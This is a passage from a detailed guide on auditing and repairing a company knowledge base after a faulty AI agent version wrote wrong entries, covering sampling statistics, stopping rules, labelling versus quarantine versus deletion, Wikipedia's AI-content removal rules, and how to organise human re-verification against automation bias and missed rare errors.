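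The company can estimate the elusion rate, the share of unflagged entries that are wrong, by checking a random sample of those entries. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would produce an error-free sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. These limits come from the one-sided version of the exact interval that *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) uses for rare labelling mistakes.

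This sample can include errors that both teams missed. After the teams remove their 1,300 entries, 10,700 remain in the window. If 200 of these are wrong, a sample of 300 should contain about six errors. If 500 are wrong, it should contain about 14.

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss many of the errors. If the company declared everything outside the window safe without checking it, elusion would be only 2%, but the company would have missed 30% of all the errors. A 1% limit on elusion allows up to 470 errors among 47,000 entries judged safe, or 18% of the estimated 2,560 errors in total. The company should report the possible number of missed errors alongside the percentage.

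The test also depends on how reliably the checkers recognise wrong entries. If they recognise only 80% of them, a clean sample of 300 means that up to about 1.2% of entries are wrong. Requiring a clean sample is also strict, because even when the true error rate is 0.3%, 59% of samples of that size contain at least one error.

In legal work, many people settled on a sample size of 2,399, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation". A sample of that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Reviewing it would take the company 200 hours, and a two-point margin is of little use when the rate is about 1%.

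### Deciding when to stop

Repeating a test until it succeeds makes the result unreliable. Suppose the elusion rate is 1%, and each time a sample of 300 entries contains errors, the company corrects them and draws another 300. Each sample has about a 5% chance of having no errors, so the chance of at least one error-free sample in ten attempts is about 40%, even though the knowledge base has barely changed.

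Lewis and colleagues show that a common rule in legal review has this flaw. Reviewers label a random sample in advance, then stop once they have found the target share of its relevant documents. If every document is relevant, the target is half and the sample has ten documents, they stop at the fifth sampled document, which they reach on average after reviewing only 45% of the collection. Stopping as soon as the target is reached favours reviews in which the sampled documents happen to turn up early.

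The remedy is to set a stricter stopping threshold before the search begins. In the invented company, staff who take no part in the search hold the list of 60 wrong entries from the window's random sample. The company wants to find at least 80% of the window's errors. If the searchers stopped after finding 48 of the 60, or 80%, they would miss that target 58% of the time. If they stopped at 54, they would miss it only 3% of the time. The staff keep the list from the searchers, who would find those 60 errors more easily than the rest if they saw it or used it to choose clues.

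The stricter rule requires extra searching, since the company will on average have found about 89% of all errors by the time it finds 54 of the 60 known ones. A larger sample reduces this extra searching. With 120 known errors, the company could stop at 104, after finding about 86% of all errors on average. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample reduced the total work, including the sampling, in almost all the situations they studied. For the company, finding the 60 extra errors for the sample would take about 33 more hours of checking, so the larger sample is worthwhile if it saves the searchers more time than that.

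Informal rules, such as stopping when new errors become rare, give no such guarantee. New errors may be rare because few remain, or because the searchers have already found most of the errors that one clue can reveal. The company's rule applies only to the window, because all 60 errors come from there. Reaching 54 doesn't show how many of the estimated 760 errors outside the window have been found. A stopping rule for those would need its own sample, and at an error rate of 2%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 entries to find 60 wrong ones.

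## Choosing between a warning label, quarantine and deletion

By the end of its search, the invented company has a rough error rate for each group of suspect entries, but nobody has read most of the entries. It should correct any entry that staff have confirmed to be wrong. It has four options for the unread ones. A confidence downgrade leaves an entry readable but marks it as unverified or ranks it lower in search. Quarantine hides an entry from readers and agents but lets staff restore it. A human check compares an entry with evidence, and entries waiting for a check form the re-verification queue. Deletion removes an entry from everything except backups.

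| Option | Effect on readers | Effect on agents | Effect on copies | How to undo it | Cost if the entry was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence downgrade | They see the statement with a warning | They may use it as if it had no warning | Copies usually lack the warning | Remove the warning | Some readers hesitate or look the fact up again |
| Quarantine | They can't find it | They can't retrieve it, if every search and link respects the status | Copies stay in use | Change the status back | Nobody can use it until someone restores it |
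| Human check | They see the entry as before until the check is done | Same as for readers | Copies stay in use unless the checker looks for them | Use the edit history | About five minutes of staff time |
| Deletion | They can't find it | They can't retrieve it once it has left the search index too | Copies stay in use | Restore a backup, if one survives | The entry may be lost for good |

Ranking an entry lower helps only if the knowledge base has a better entry to retrieve instead. If a company has only one article on refund deadlines, its support agent will probably retrieve that article however low it ranks.

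### Dealing with copies

None of the four options affects copies of an entry, such as the wrong refund deadline that another agent saved on a customer's account.

Wang and colleagues describe records that would solve this. If a system logs which memories an agent retrieved and links them to the agent's later claims, actions and new memories, staff can trace what came from a bad entry and invalidate only that. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports a test of a similar idea, where an agent stores each verdict with the reasons for it and consults those reasons when it needs the verdict again. This was nearly as safe as checking everything and took 37% fewer verification calls in the main setting. This method works only as far as the writer recorded the reasons, so it can protect new entries but not the 12,000 from the exposure window. Staff still have to search those for the claim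 itself.

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends acting before the copies spread. When a check finds an invented fact in an agent's output, *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* advises flagging every memory the agent wrote in that session. Other agents should not use those memories until they have been re-validated, and an alert should tell agents that have already read them to discard what they read. AWS's own memory service marks outdated memories as invalid instead of deleting them, which keeps a record for later investigations. AWS wrote this guidance for its own products and gives no measurements. Following it also requires knowing which session each memory came from, which the invented company often doesn't know.

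### How support teams label their articles

Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), now called Knowledge-Centered Success, is a method for running support knowledge bases in which staff write and improve articles as they solve customers' problems. The Consortium for Service Innovation, which maintains KCS, lists four levels of confidence in an article in its *Glossary of KCS Terms*: work in progress, not validated, validated and archived. An article can move between "not validated" and "validated" several times. The consortium also recommends in *Technique 5.2* that the software show readers the level, because it affects how much they trust the article.

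"Archived" is close to quarantine. An archived article no longer appears when people search or browse, but they can still open it from an incident that already links to it or through an advanced search that includes archived articles. This lets a person check what a customer was told. An agent might be able to follow the same link, so the company should block agents from opening archived articles by any route.

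"Not validated" is a less suitable label for entries from a faulty agent version. In the practice the University of Maryland describes, articles get this label because they lack feedback, haven't been used by other staff or are poorly formatted, so it marks them as new or unfinished rather than suspect. If the company put 2,000 suspect entries under the same label, readers couldn't tell them from ordinary drafts. A more specific warning, such as "May give the wrong price. Check the billing system before quoting it," would set them apart and tell readers what to do.

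The labels can also reflect who published an article rather than whether anyone checked it. ServiceNow, which sells support software, explains in *managing kcs article states* that its KCS add-on sets the confidence level automatically when someone publishes an article. Articles by people with certain roles, such as knowledge coach, become "validated" immediately, and an agent that publishes through an account with such a role would get the same label. Articles from before the add-on was switched on have the level "none". The University of Maryland validates articles that meet a content checklist and get enough views, but a wrong article can be popular. The company should therefore not exempt "validated" entries from its search.

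### Whether agents heed an "unverified" label

People can read a warning and decide to look a fact up. To find out whether agents do the same, Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave an agent the job of granting, denying or escalating requests for access to a computer system. The agent relied on a stored entry about each user's clearance, which was too high. In one version, the entry stated the clearance as a fact. In another, it had a passive label (recorded earlier, not reconciled). Kwon then repeated the test with correct entries to see whether the label made the agent escalate requests that it should have decided itself:

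| Model | Wrongly granted, no label | Wrongly granted, with label | Needlessly escalated when the entry was correct, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

When the entry was wrong, the label had no effect on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen and almost none on Llama. It worked on the two Claude models, but it also made them much less useful when the entry was correct. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped every model from wrongly granting requests, but it also made them escalate every request that depended on a correct entry, so in practice it had the same effect as hiding the entry.

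Putting the doubt into the statement itself worked better. When Kwon wrote that Alice's admin status was "recorded but never verified", the models wrongly granted at most 1% of requests. With "probably", three of the five models still granted 24% to 40%, and most models treated "reportedly" like a plain fact. Adding a forged claim that the information came from the system of record did not change how often the models granted requests.

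The other change was to let the agent look up the user in a reliable directory. With that second source, the three models that Kwon tested made every decision correctly and escalated nothing. Similarly, for an entry about a price, the agent could query the billing system before it answers. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) proposes more generally that agents should treat what they find as a hypothesis until they have checked it against the live system, and that search should rank entries lower the longer ago they were last verified.

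A warning may also disappear when software rewrites the entry. Kwon gave Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion. In every trial, both stored it as a plain fact about her clearance. A simpler store that kept each message word for word never did this. The company should therefore exclude labelled entries from any job that merges or summarises memories.

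Kwon, an independent researcher, built the scenarios by hand, and each model gave one fixed answer per scenario, so the percentages describe those scenarios and not agents in general. The models are also older or smaller than the strongest ones available now. The company can test its own agent the same way, using 25 wrong and 25 correct entries, with and without the label.

### A rule for choosing

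The best option depends on how likely an entry is to be wrong and on how much staff time each outcome saves or wastes. Suppose that checking an entry takes five minutes. Over the rest of its life, a correct entry without a label saves 6 minutes 40 seconds of staff time, and a wrong one wastes an hour in complaints and corrections. With an "unverified" label, a correct entry saves five minutes and a wrong one wastes 20, because some readers will look the fact up. A quarantined or deleted entry neither saves nor wastes time.

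If *p* is the chance that the entry is wrong, the average value of each option is:

*keep* = 2 × (1 − *p*) − 18 × *p* = 2 − 20*p*

*label* = 1.5 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p* = 1.5 − 7.5*p*

*check* = 2 × (1 − *p*) − 1.5 = 0.5 − 2*p*

*withdraw* = 0

The formula for checking assumes that the checker recognises every wrong entry and removes it. Setting each option equal to the next gives the limits. Keeping and labelling are equally good at 4%, labelling and checking at about 18%, and checking and withdrawing at 25%. The company should therefore keep entries below 4%, label those from 4% to 18%, check those from 18% to 25% and withdraw the rest. Applied to groups from the example:

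| Group | Chance of being wrong | Keep | Label | Check | Withdraw | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries outside the exposure window | 2% | **1.60** | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0 | Keep |
| The window as a whole | 15% | −1.00 | **0.38** | 0.20 | 0 | Label |
| Entries from the first week with version 8's fingerprint | about 20% | −2.00 | 0.00 | **0.10** | 0 | Check |
| Entries that transcripts show version 8 wrote | 45% | −7.00 | −1.88 | −0.40 | **0** | Withdraw |

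Labelling all 12,000 entries from the window would be worth about 4,500 units, or 250 hours of staff time. But their 15% error rate is an average of 45% for version 8's entries and 2% for the rest. If the company could separate the two groups perfectly, it would withdraw 3,600 entries and keep 8,400, which would be worth about 13,400 units, three times as much. Dates and fingerprints can't separate them perfectly, but each clue that splits a group into a safer and a riskier part adds some of that extra value.

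When to use a label depends on whether readers heed it. The figures above assume that a label prevents two-thirds of the harm from a wrong entry and loses a quarter of the value of a correct one. In Kwon's test, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to these rates. If a needless escalation makes a correct entry worthless, that model's rates make labelling the best choice when the chance that an entry is wrong is about 6% to 20%. With the other four models' rates, labelling is never better than all the alternatives. If agents like those four are an entry's main readers, the company should keep the entry when that chance is below about 8%, check it from 8% to 25% and withdraw it above 25%.

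### When the limits move

Some entries can do far more harm than a wrong price, such as instructions for restoring a customer's database that would erase it instead. The limits also depend on how often people use an entry and on how good the checkers are:

| Situation | Keep | Label | Check | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | Below 4% | 4% to 18% | 18% to 25% | Above 25% |
| An error costs ten times as much, with or without a label | Below 0.4% | 0.4% to 1.7% | 1.7% to 25% | Above 25% |
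| The same, and checkers miss one wrong entry in ten | Below 0.4% | 0.4% to 2.4% | 2.4% to 2.5% | Above 2.5% |
| An entry gets ten times as much use | Below 0.8% | Never | 0.8% to 92.5% | Above 92.5% |
| An entry gets a tenth as much use | Below 4% | 4% to 20% | Never | Above 20% |

When errors are dangerous, the company can no longer keep the 2% group without checking it, even though none of those entries date from the window. The limit for withdrawing stays at 25% if checkers never make mistakes, because a perfect check costs the same however harmful the error would have been. If they miss one wrong entry in ten, the limit falls to 2.5%, because a wrong entry that passes the check still does its full harm.

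In the original case, checking is the best option only within a narrow range of suspicion, and if checkers overlook more than about 3% of wrong entries, labelling or withdrawing is always at least as good. But a checker who finds an error can often correct it in the same five minutes. A corrected entry is worth 2 units, so checking is then worth 0.5 units at any level of suspicion and beats every other option above about 13%. This is a strong reason to quarantine the 45% group rather than delete it, because the company can withdraw those entries today and still correct them when staff have time.

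### Wikipedia's rule on presumptive removal

Presumptive removal means taking down a group of entries because of who probably wrote them, without checking each one. English Wikipedia has the most detailed public rules for it. In March 2026, more than 40 editors took part in a discussion that overwhelmingly supported banning text generated by language models from new and existing articles, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing.

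Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* (2026) applies when an editor has a history of AI use. It sets three requirements:

1. The editor who added the text is blocked for AI use, or is inactive, or admits to using AI and agrees to a clean-up, or other editors have agreed at a noticeboard that removal is appropriate. "Inactive" means no more than five edits to articles in the last 30 days.
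2. If the editor is blocked, nobody is appealing or discussing the block, and the editor has had enough time to appeal, usually about a week.
3. The text to be removed matches edits that are very likely AI-generated in both timing and pattern.

The third requirement obliges whoever does the clean-up to work out when the editor started using AI.

If these requirements are met, anyone can undo the editor's changes to existing articles without reviewing each one. Articles with no other significant contributor go through proposed deletion. An editor puts a notice on the article, and if nobody removes it within five days, an uninvolved administrator confirms that the requirements are met and deletes the article. Each removal should come with links to the guideline and to the discussion that justifies the removal, along with an invitation to restore the text.

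Anyone may restore the text, but they take responsibility for it. They have to review all of the content and its sources closely, for example by checking that the sources are reliable and support the claims, and rework the text where necessary. If an administrator has deleted the article, any editor can ask for it back on the same terms. People who repeatedly restore text that breaks the rules risk sanctions.

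The invented company could adopt most of this. Its timing and pattern test would select entries from the last two weeks of the window that have version 8's fingerprint. Version 8 wrote about 87% of these roughly 1,660 entries. The company could quarantine them all, with a link to the investigation, and let any employee restore an entry after checking it against a transcript or record.

Wikipedia bans AI-generated text even when it is accurate, so evidence of authorship is enough to justify removal. But the company wants its agents to write entries, so it also needs evidence that the group has a high error rate. By the earlier estimates, about 650 of the 1,660 entries are wrong and about 1,000 are sound.

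### Speedy deletion for the clearest cases

Wikipedia also adopted a faster deletion procedure in August 2025. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion, but criterion G15 lets an administrator skip it for pages that "could only plausibly have been generated by large language models" (*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*) and that presumably had no reasonable human review. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that if people can generate bogus content quickly, others need a way to delete it just as quickly.

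Either of two signs is enough for Wikipedia to delete a page rapidly, according to heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. One is text in which a chatbot addresses its user, such as "Here is your article about", which shows that the submitter didn't proofread the page. The other is an obviously false source, such as a book that doesn't exist or a paper about a beetle species cited in a computer science article. Stylistic signs such as promotional language or curly quotation marks are not sufficient by themselves, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of the volunteer group that cleans up AI text on Wikipedia, called the rule a "band-aid" that covers the most obvious cases.

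Wikipedia's *Criteria for speedy deletion* reserves the procedure for pages with no practical chance of surviving a discussion. The rule is narrow because only administrators can reverse a deletion. The invented company could use a similar test and delete only entries that nobody would defend, such as a note containing the agent's apology for not finding the customer's file, or one that refers to a support ticket that never existed. Programs can find most of these, and a person can confirm each in a few seconds.

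### Arguments against mass removal

The main objection to deletion is that it also removes sound entries, which would be the majority at the invented company. A sound entry about a customer may be the only record of what the customer asked for, and *Memory Is a Derivation* found that losing an entry can do as much damage as distorting it.

On Wikipedia, anyone can restore removed text after checking it. This shifts the work of checking from the people cleaning up to those who want the text back, which is fair when a few people can generate text faster than others can review it. It works less well for a company's internal notes, because readers may notice that an encyclopedia article is missing, but nobody looks for a hidden note about a customer's contract until the customer calls. The company should therefore show staff that a quarantined entry exists, and let them open it, whenever they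 work on that customer's account.

Another objection is that the evidence of authorship can be wrong. In the thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* on a forum for online community managers, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. The editor filed two formal complaints without success, and mentions reports that several people left the German Wikipedia after similar accusations. This is one side of a dispute that was still going on, but such errors are inevitable if a detector's score is enough to accuse someone. At the expert readers' false-flag rate of 3.3%, a search of the 38,000 entries outside the window would wrongly flag about 1,200 that people wrote.

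Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, and its volunteer moderators deleted posts they judged to be AI-written. In May 2023, the company that owns the site told them to stop in most cases, arguing that the detection methods led to too many false accusations. Many moderators went on strike in June because they expected the new policy to let large numbers of bad answers stay up. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on new rules.

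Wikipedia's guideline avoids part of this problem by requiring evidence about a particular editor before anyone removes a batch of edits. The invented company has an even easier task because it suspects a software version, not a person whose reputation is at stake. But about 220 of the 1,660 entries in its quarantine would be by other authors, including employees, who should be told why their work has disappeared.

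Finally, removing one author's entries can give false confidence in the rest. Heise reports that the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung checked 1,000 random articles on the German Wikipedia and found outdated information in about 20% and demonstrably false information in almost as many. Supporters of removal can still point to the difference in error rates at the invented company, 45% for the faulty version against 2% for everyone else. If the rates were close, there would be no reason to single out the faulty version's entries.

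### When to delete instead of quarantine

Quarantine is the better default because it costs little and staff can reverse it. Deletion is the better choice in a few situations.

The law may require deletion. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in certain circumstances demand that an organisation erase their personal data, and keeping a hidden copy doesn't satisfy that demand. The regulation supports quarantine in other cases, because someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can ask the organisation to restrict its use while it checks. A lawsuit can oblige the organisation to preserve entries it would rather delete, so a lawyer should approve any mass deletion.

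Some entries are dangerous even in quarantine. If an agent saved a customer's password or card number in a note, anyone who gains access to the quarantine can read it. An entry also remains dangerous if the company can't be sure that the quarantine hides it from all its agents, for example because an old search index still contains the text.

A knowledge base may also hold almost nothing worth keeping. One developer kept only 224 of the 10,134 entries in an agent memory store. At that rate, staff would check 45 entries to find one worth saving, which would take 68 units to save an entry worth 2. If the original conversations still exist, deleting the whole store and having a sound agent version extract the memories again takes fewer units.

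Before deleting an entry, the company should stop the software from recreating it. A memory system that still has access to a faulty summary or an old conversation can extract the same false claim from it. The company can prevent some of this by keeping a short record of each deletion, with the entry's identifier, the date, the reason and, where the law allows, the claim the software should not store again.

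## Re-checking entries by hand

Labels and quarantine limit the harm from suspect entries, but someone still has to compare the entries with evidence to find out which are wrong. Suppose each check takes five minutes, as before, plus one minute to record the result. The 12,000 entries from the exposure window would then take 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks for one person working on nothing else. Some entries will do harm before they are checked, so the order of checking matters.

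### Putting the queue in order

The re-verification queue should start with the entries where a minute of checking prevents the most harm:

*priority* = *chance of error* × *readings per month* × *harm per reading* / *minutes to check*

Readings include those by agents, which the search log can count. Harm is the staff time lost each time somebody relies on the entry and it is wrong. Four entries from the invented company show how the rule works:

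| Entry | Chance of error | Readings per month | Minutes lost per reading if wrong | Minutes to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund article from the window's last week, with version 8's fingerprint | 39% | 60 | 10 | 6 | 39 |
| Instructions for restoring a customer's database, written before the window | 2% | 2 | 6,000 | 30 | 8 |
| Article on resetting a password, from the first week, without the fingerprint | 3% | 500 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
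| Note on when one customer prefers a call, from the last week, with the fingerprint | 39% | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.1 |

A priority of 39 means that each minute of checking should save 39 minutes of lost time per month. The refund article and the customer note are equally likely to be wrong, but the article's priority is 400 times as high. If the company sorted entries only by how likely they are to be wrong, it would check these two first and the database instructions last. The time saved by checking the note would take about ten months to match the time spent, so the note can stay in quarantine until the customer next calls.

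The harm figures are guesses, but rough ones are good enough because entries differ so much. Staff should recalculate the priorities every week. If nearly all of the first 50 articles on a subject are sound, the rest on that subject can move down in priority. Notes that depend on the same transcript should be checked together.

The time spent on each entry should vary too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a check as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks steadily with time. Below a certain error rate, checking costs more than it saves:

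*break-even rate* = *k* / (*c* − *r*)

Here *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, *c* is the time lost if the error is missed and *r* is the time it takes to fix. With *k* and *r* at five minutes and *c* at an hour, the break-even rate is 9%, close to the 8% above which checking beat leaving an entry alone in the earlier comparison. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, the break-even rate falls below 0.1%, which is why the database instructions are worth checking. Above the break-even rate, the best checking time is *k* × ln(*error rate* / *break-even rate*). At the 9% rate, that is about seven minutes for an entry with a 39% chance of being wrong and two and a half for one with a 15% chance.

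These predictions come from a model, and Lijo tested only AI reviewers, which tended to check either nearly everything or nearly nothing. Still, the model suggests that overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it. In Lijo's main example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, including losses from missed errors, while one who thinks they are ten times more common loses seven.

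### Keeping a random share

At six minutes each, one person can check 400 entries in a 40-hour week. The company should use about 40 of those checks on entries drawn at random from the whole knowledge base and the other 360 on entries at the top of the queue. At that rate, checking the 1,660 entries from the last two weeks that have the fingerprint would take under five weeks. Staff would find about 650 errors among them, compared with about 250 among the same number of random entries from those two weeks.

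Only the random checks can keep the estimate of total errors current. Applying the ranked entries' 39% error rate to the whole window would give about 4,700 errors instead of 1,800. The random checks also show whether the ranking works. If entries at the top of the queue are wrong no more often than randomly chosen ones, the company should reconsider the clues it uses to rank them.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also gave the unflagged cases an ordinary review. The combined method was more vulnerable to mistakes in correcting flagged cases, because nobody looked at those cases again. The company's random draw should therefore include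 entries that staff have already checked.

### What a reviewer should see

The reviewer needs to see the exact claim within its entry, the evidence for or against it, the date of each, and a link to the full transcript or document. The possible verdicts should match what happens next:

| Verdict | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence states the claim | Return the entry to normal use |
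| Outdated | The claim was true when written | Update it, without counting it as the author's error |
| Contradicted | The evidence shows that the claim was false when written | Correct it and search for copies |
| No evidence | The reviewer searched the listed sources and found nothing | Keep the warning or the quarantine |
| Needs an expert | The answer depends on a rule that the reviewer doesn't know | Send it to the owner of the subject |

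People can be less likely to choose a verdict if it requires extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to compare greenhouse-gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, with tables in company reports. Half of them had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. This group accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so its overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the other half). Where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, the company should let reviewers mark a claim as contradicted with one click and enter the correction as a separate step.

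### Showing the model's verdict or hiding it

If a language model has already reviewed an entry, the screen could show its verdict from the start. This saves time but encourages automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from breast screening. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a newer study that used 60 mammograms.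 On those where the AI had missed a finding, radiologists without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. Both test sets contained far more AI mistakes than a radiologist would usually see.

Doctors also miss errors in text. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. The experiment didn't include physicians who wrote replies without AI. Support staff do a similar task when they approve an agent's article.

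*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives the best argument for showing the verdict. It compared people who checked legal requirements with and without an AI's recommendations. The assisted reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. However, that AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement. With models like those in the DERIVAUDIT test, most wrong entries would reach the employee already marked "supported".

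People also don't reliably recognize which advice to reject. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7% of all trials) and about 28% of the correct advice (20.8% of all trials). As a result, their decisions were right about 64% of the time, less often than the AI's advice.

The company should hide the verdict until the reviewer has reached one. Earlier research, as summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), found that people rely less blindly on an AI if they decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, except where checking the AI's answer is easy. One procedure that follows from this is:

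1. The reviewer sees the claim and the evidence, and answers a narrow question, such as "What refund period does the policy give?"
2. The reviewer chooses a verdict and states how sure they are, from 0% to 100%.
3. The screen shows the model's verdict and the passage it quoted.
4. The reviewer can change the verdict, and the system saves both versions.
5. If the reviewer and the model still disagree, a second person decides.

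Asking people narrow questions has some experimental support. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly, a gain that could be due to chance. It found no such imbalance when people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers.

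The fourth step may change few verdicts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts clearly agreed less with the wrong ratings, but they revised their own rating in only 21% of those cases, versus 17% when the AI was right. The company should therefore treat disagreement as the signal, whether or not the reviewer revises their verdict.

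### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including letters, baggage scans and medical images. It describes miss rates that rose from 10% to 30% or 40% just because targets became rarer. People needed more evidence before they would report a rare target, but they weren't significantly worse at telling targets from harmless objects. The effect was not significantly smaller in professionals such as radiologists than in novices.

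The size of the effect is uncertain because the smaller studies reported larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. Comparing a sentence with a transcript is also a different task from searching an image. People do overlook errors in text even when errors are common. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in a paper, and short training helped only modestly. The trial doesn't show whether the reviewers would have done worse if errors had been rare.

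If the effect applies to text, it will get stronger as the invented company's reviewers work through the queue. About four in ten entries are wrong at the start, but near the end it may be two or three in a hundred, and the reviewers will be used to approving entries. If they then find fewer errors, part of the reason could be that they are less alert. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI output generally, that better accuracy can make checking harder because people disproportionately miss the rare errors that remain.

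### Planted errors, second readers and short sessions

Airports already mix known targets into routine work. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake weapon to some X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners when they have spotted it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T to 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, students found 75.6% of the targets with planted displays and 68.0% without. But when the researchers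 planted only one kind, detection of the other did not improve.

The company should therefore plant every kind of error it expects: invented facts, distorted ones, outdated ones and true facts joined by an unsupported link. The planted errors should also go in both directions, with some prices too high and others too low. In an experiment described in Monash University's *AI blind spot*, teachers corrected deliberately wrong grades differently depending on whether the grades were too harsh or too lenient.

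*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planting targets with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. Planting increased the share of artificial images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, so the researchers did not recommend a clinical trial. The experiments were small, with 14 initial readers in each.

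Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger field experiment, reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, in which 290 people on a crowdsourcing platform looked for cancerous blood cells. They received feedback only on images with known answers. When half of these known images were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, but again raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes the low-prevalence effect stronger. The type of feedback also explains this seeming conflict, because most feedback after every item confirms that there was nothing to find, whereas feedback on a balanced set of known items does not.

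The invented company can tolerate false alarms because a second person can settle each one in a few minutes. Early in the queue, ten planted errors a week are enough to measure how many the reviewers catch. Once only 5% of the real entries are wrong, the company could raise the number to 40 out of 400 checks. About 14% of the entries the reviewers see would then be wrong. The company should tell the reviewers that it plants errors, and keep the planted errors inside the review tool so that no customer or agent can read them.

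Planted errors also help correct the estimates. If reviewers catch 32 of 40 planted errors, or 80%, then finding 20 real errors in a random sample implies that the sample contains about 25. This holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

Evidence on second readers is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs of readers missed fewer targets than single readers, and research in which people did better when each searched for a different type of target. Becker and colleagues cite another experiment in which a second reader did not help, and Chen and Howe add that when one reader misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. In student data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the images contained one, and a majority vote among seven people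 missed even more.

A second reader also doubles the cost, so the company should reserve second readers for dangerous entries and uncertain verdicts, and give them a different job from the first. One reader could check figures and dates while the other looks for unsupported causes. Asking reviewers how sure they are shows which verdicts are uncertain. In the field experiment, where a fifth of the known images were cancerous, majority votes based on yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When participants gave probabilities and the researchers corrected for a tendency to underestimate, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Each image needed nine judgements, which is too many for a support team, but collecting probabilities takes almost no extra effort.

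Short sessions are a sensible precaution against tiredness, but the evidence that they reduce misses is weak. Chen and Howe note that the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen items, which is a reason to spread planted errors through the day rather than put them all in a morning warm-up. Becker and colleagues report that two ways of slowing people down, forcing them to wait before answering and splitting each display into two parts, both failed to remove the effect.

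### What to write down at each check

Each check is a chance to add some of the provenance that the entry lacked:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and text checked | "Customers have 30 days to claim a refund", with a checksum of the whole article |
| Reviewer | The employee's own account, not a shared one |
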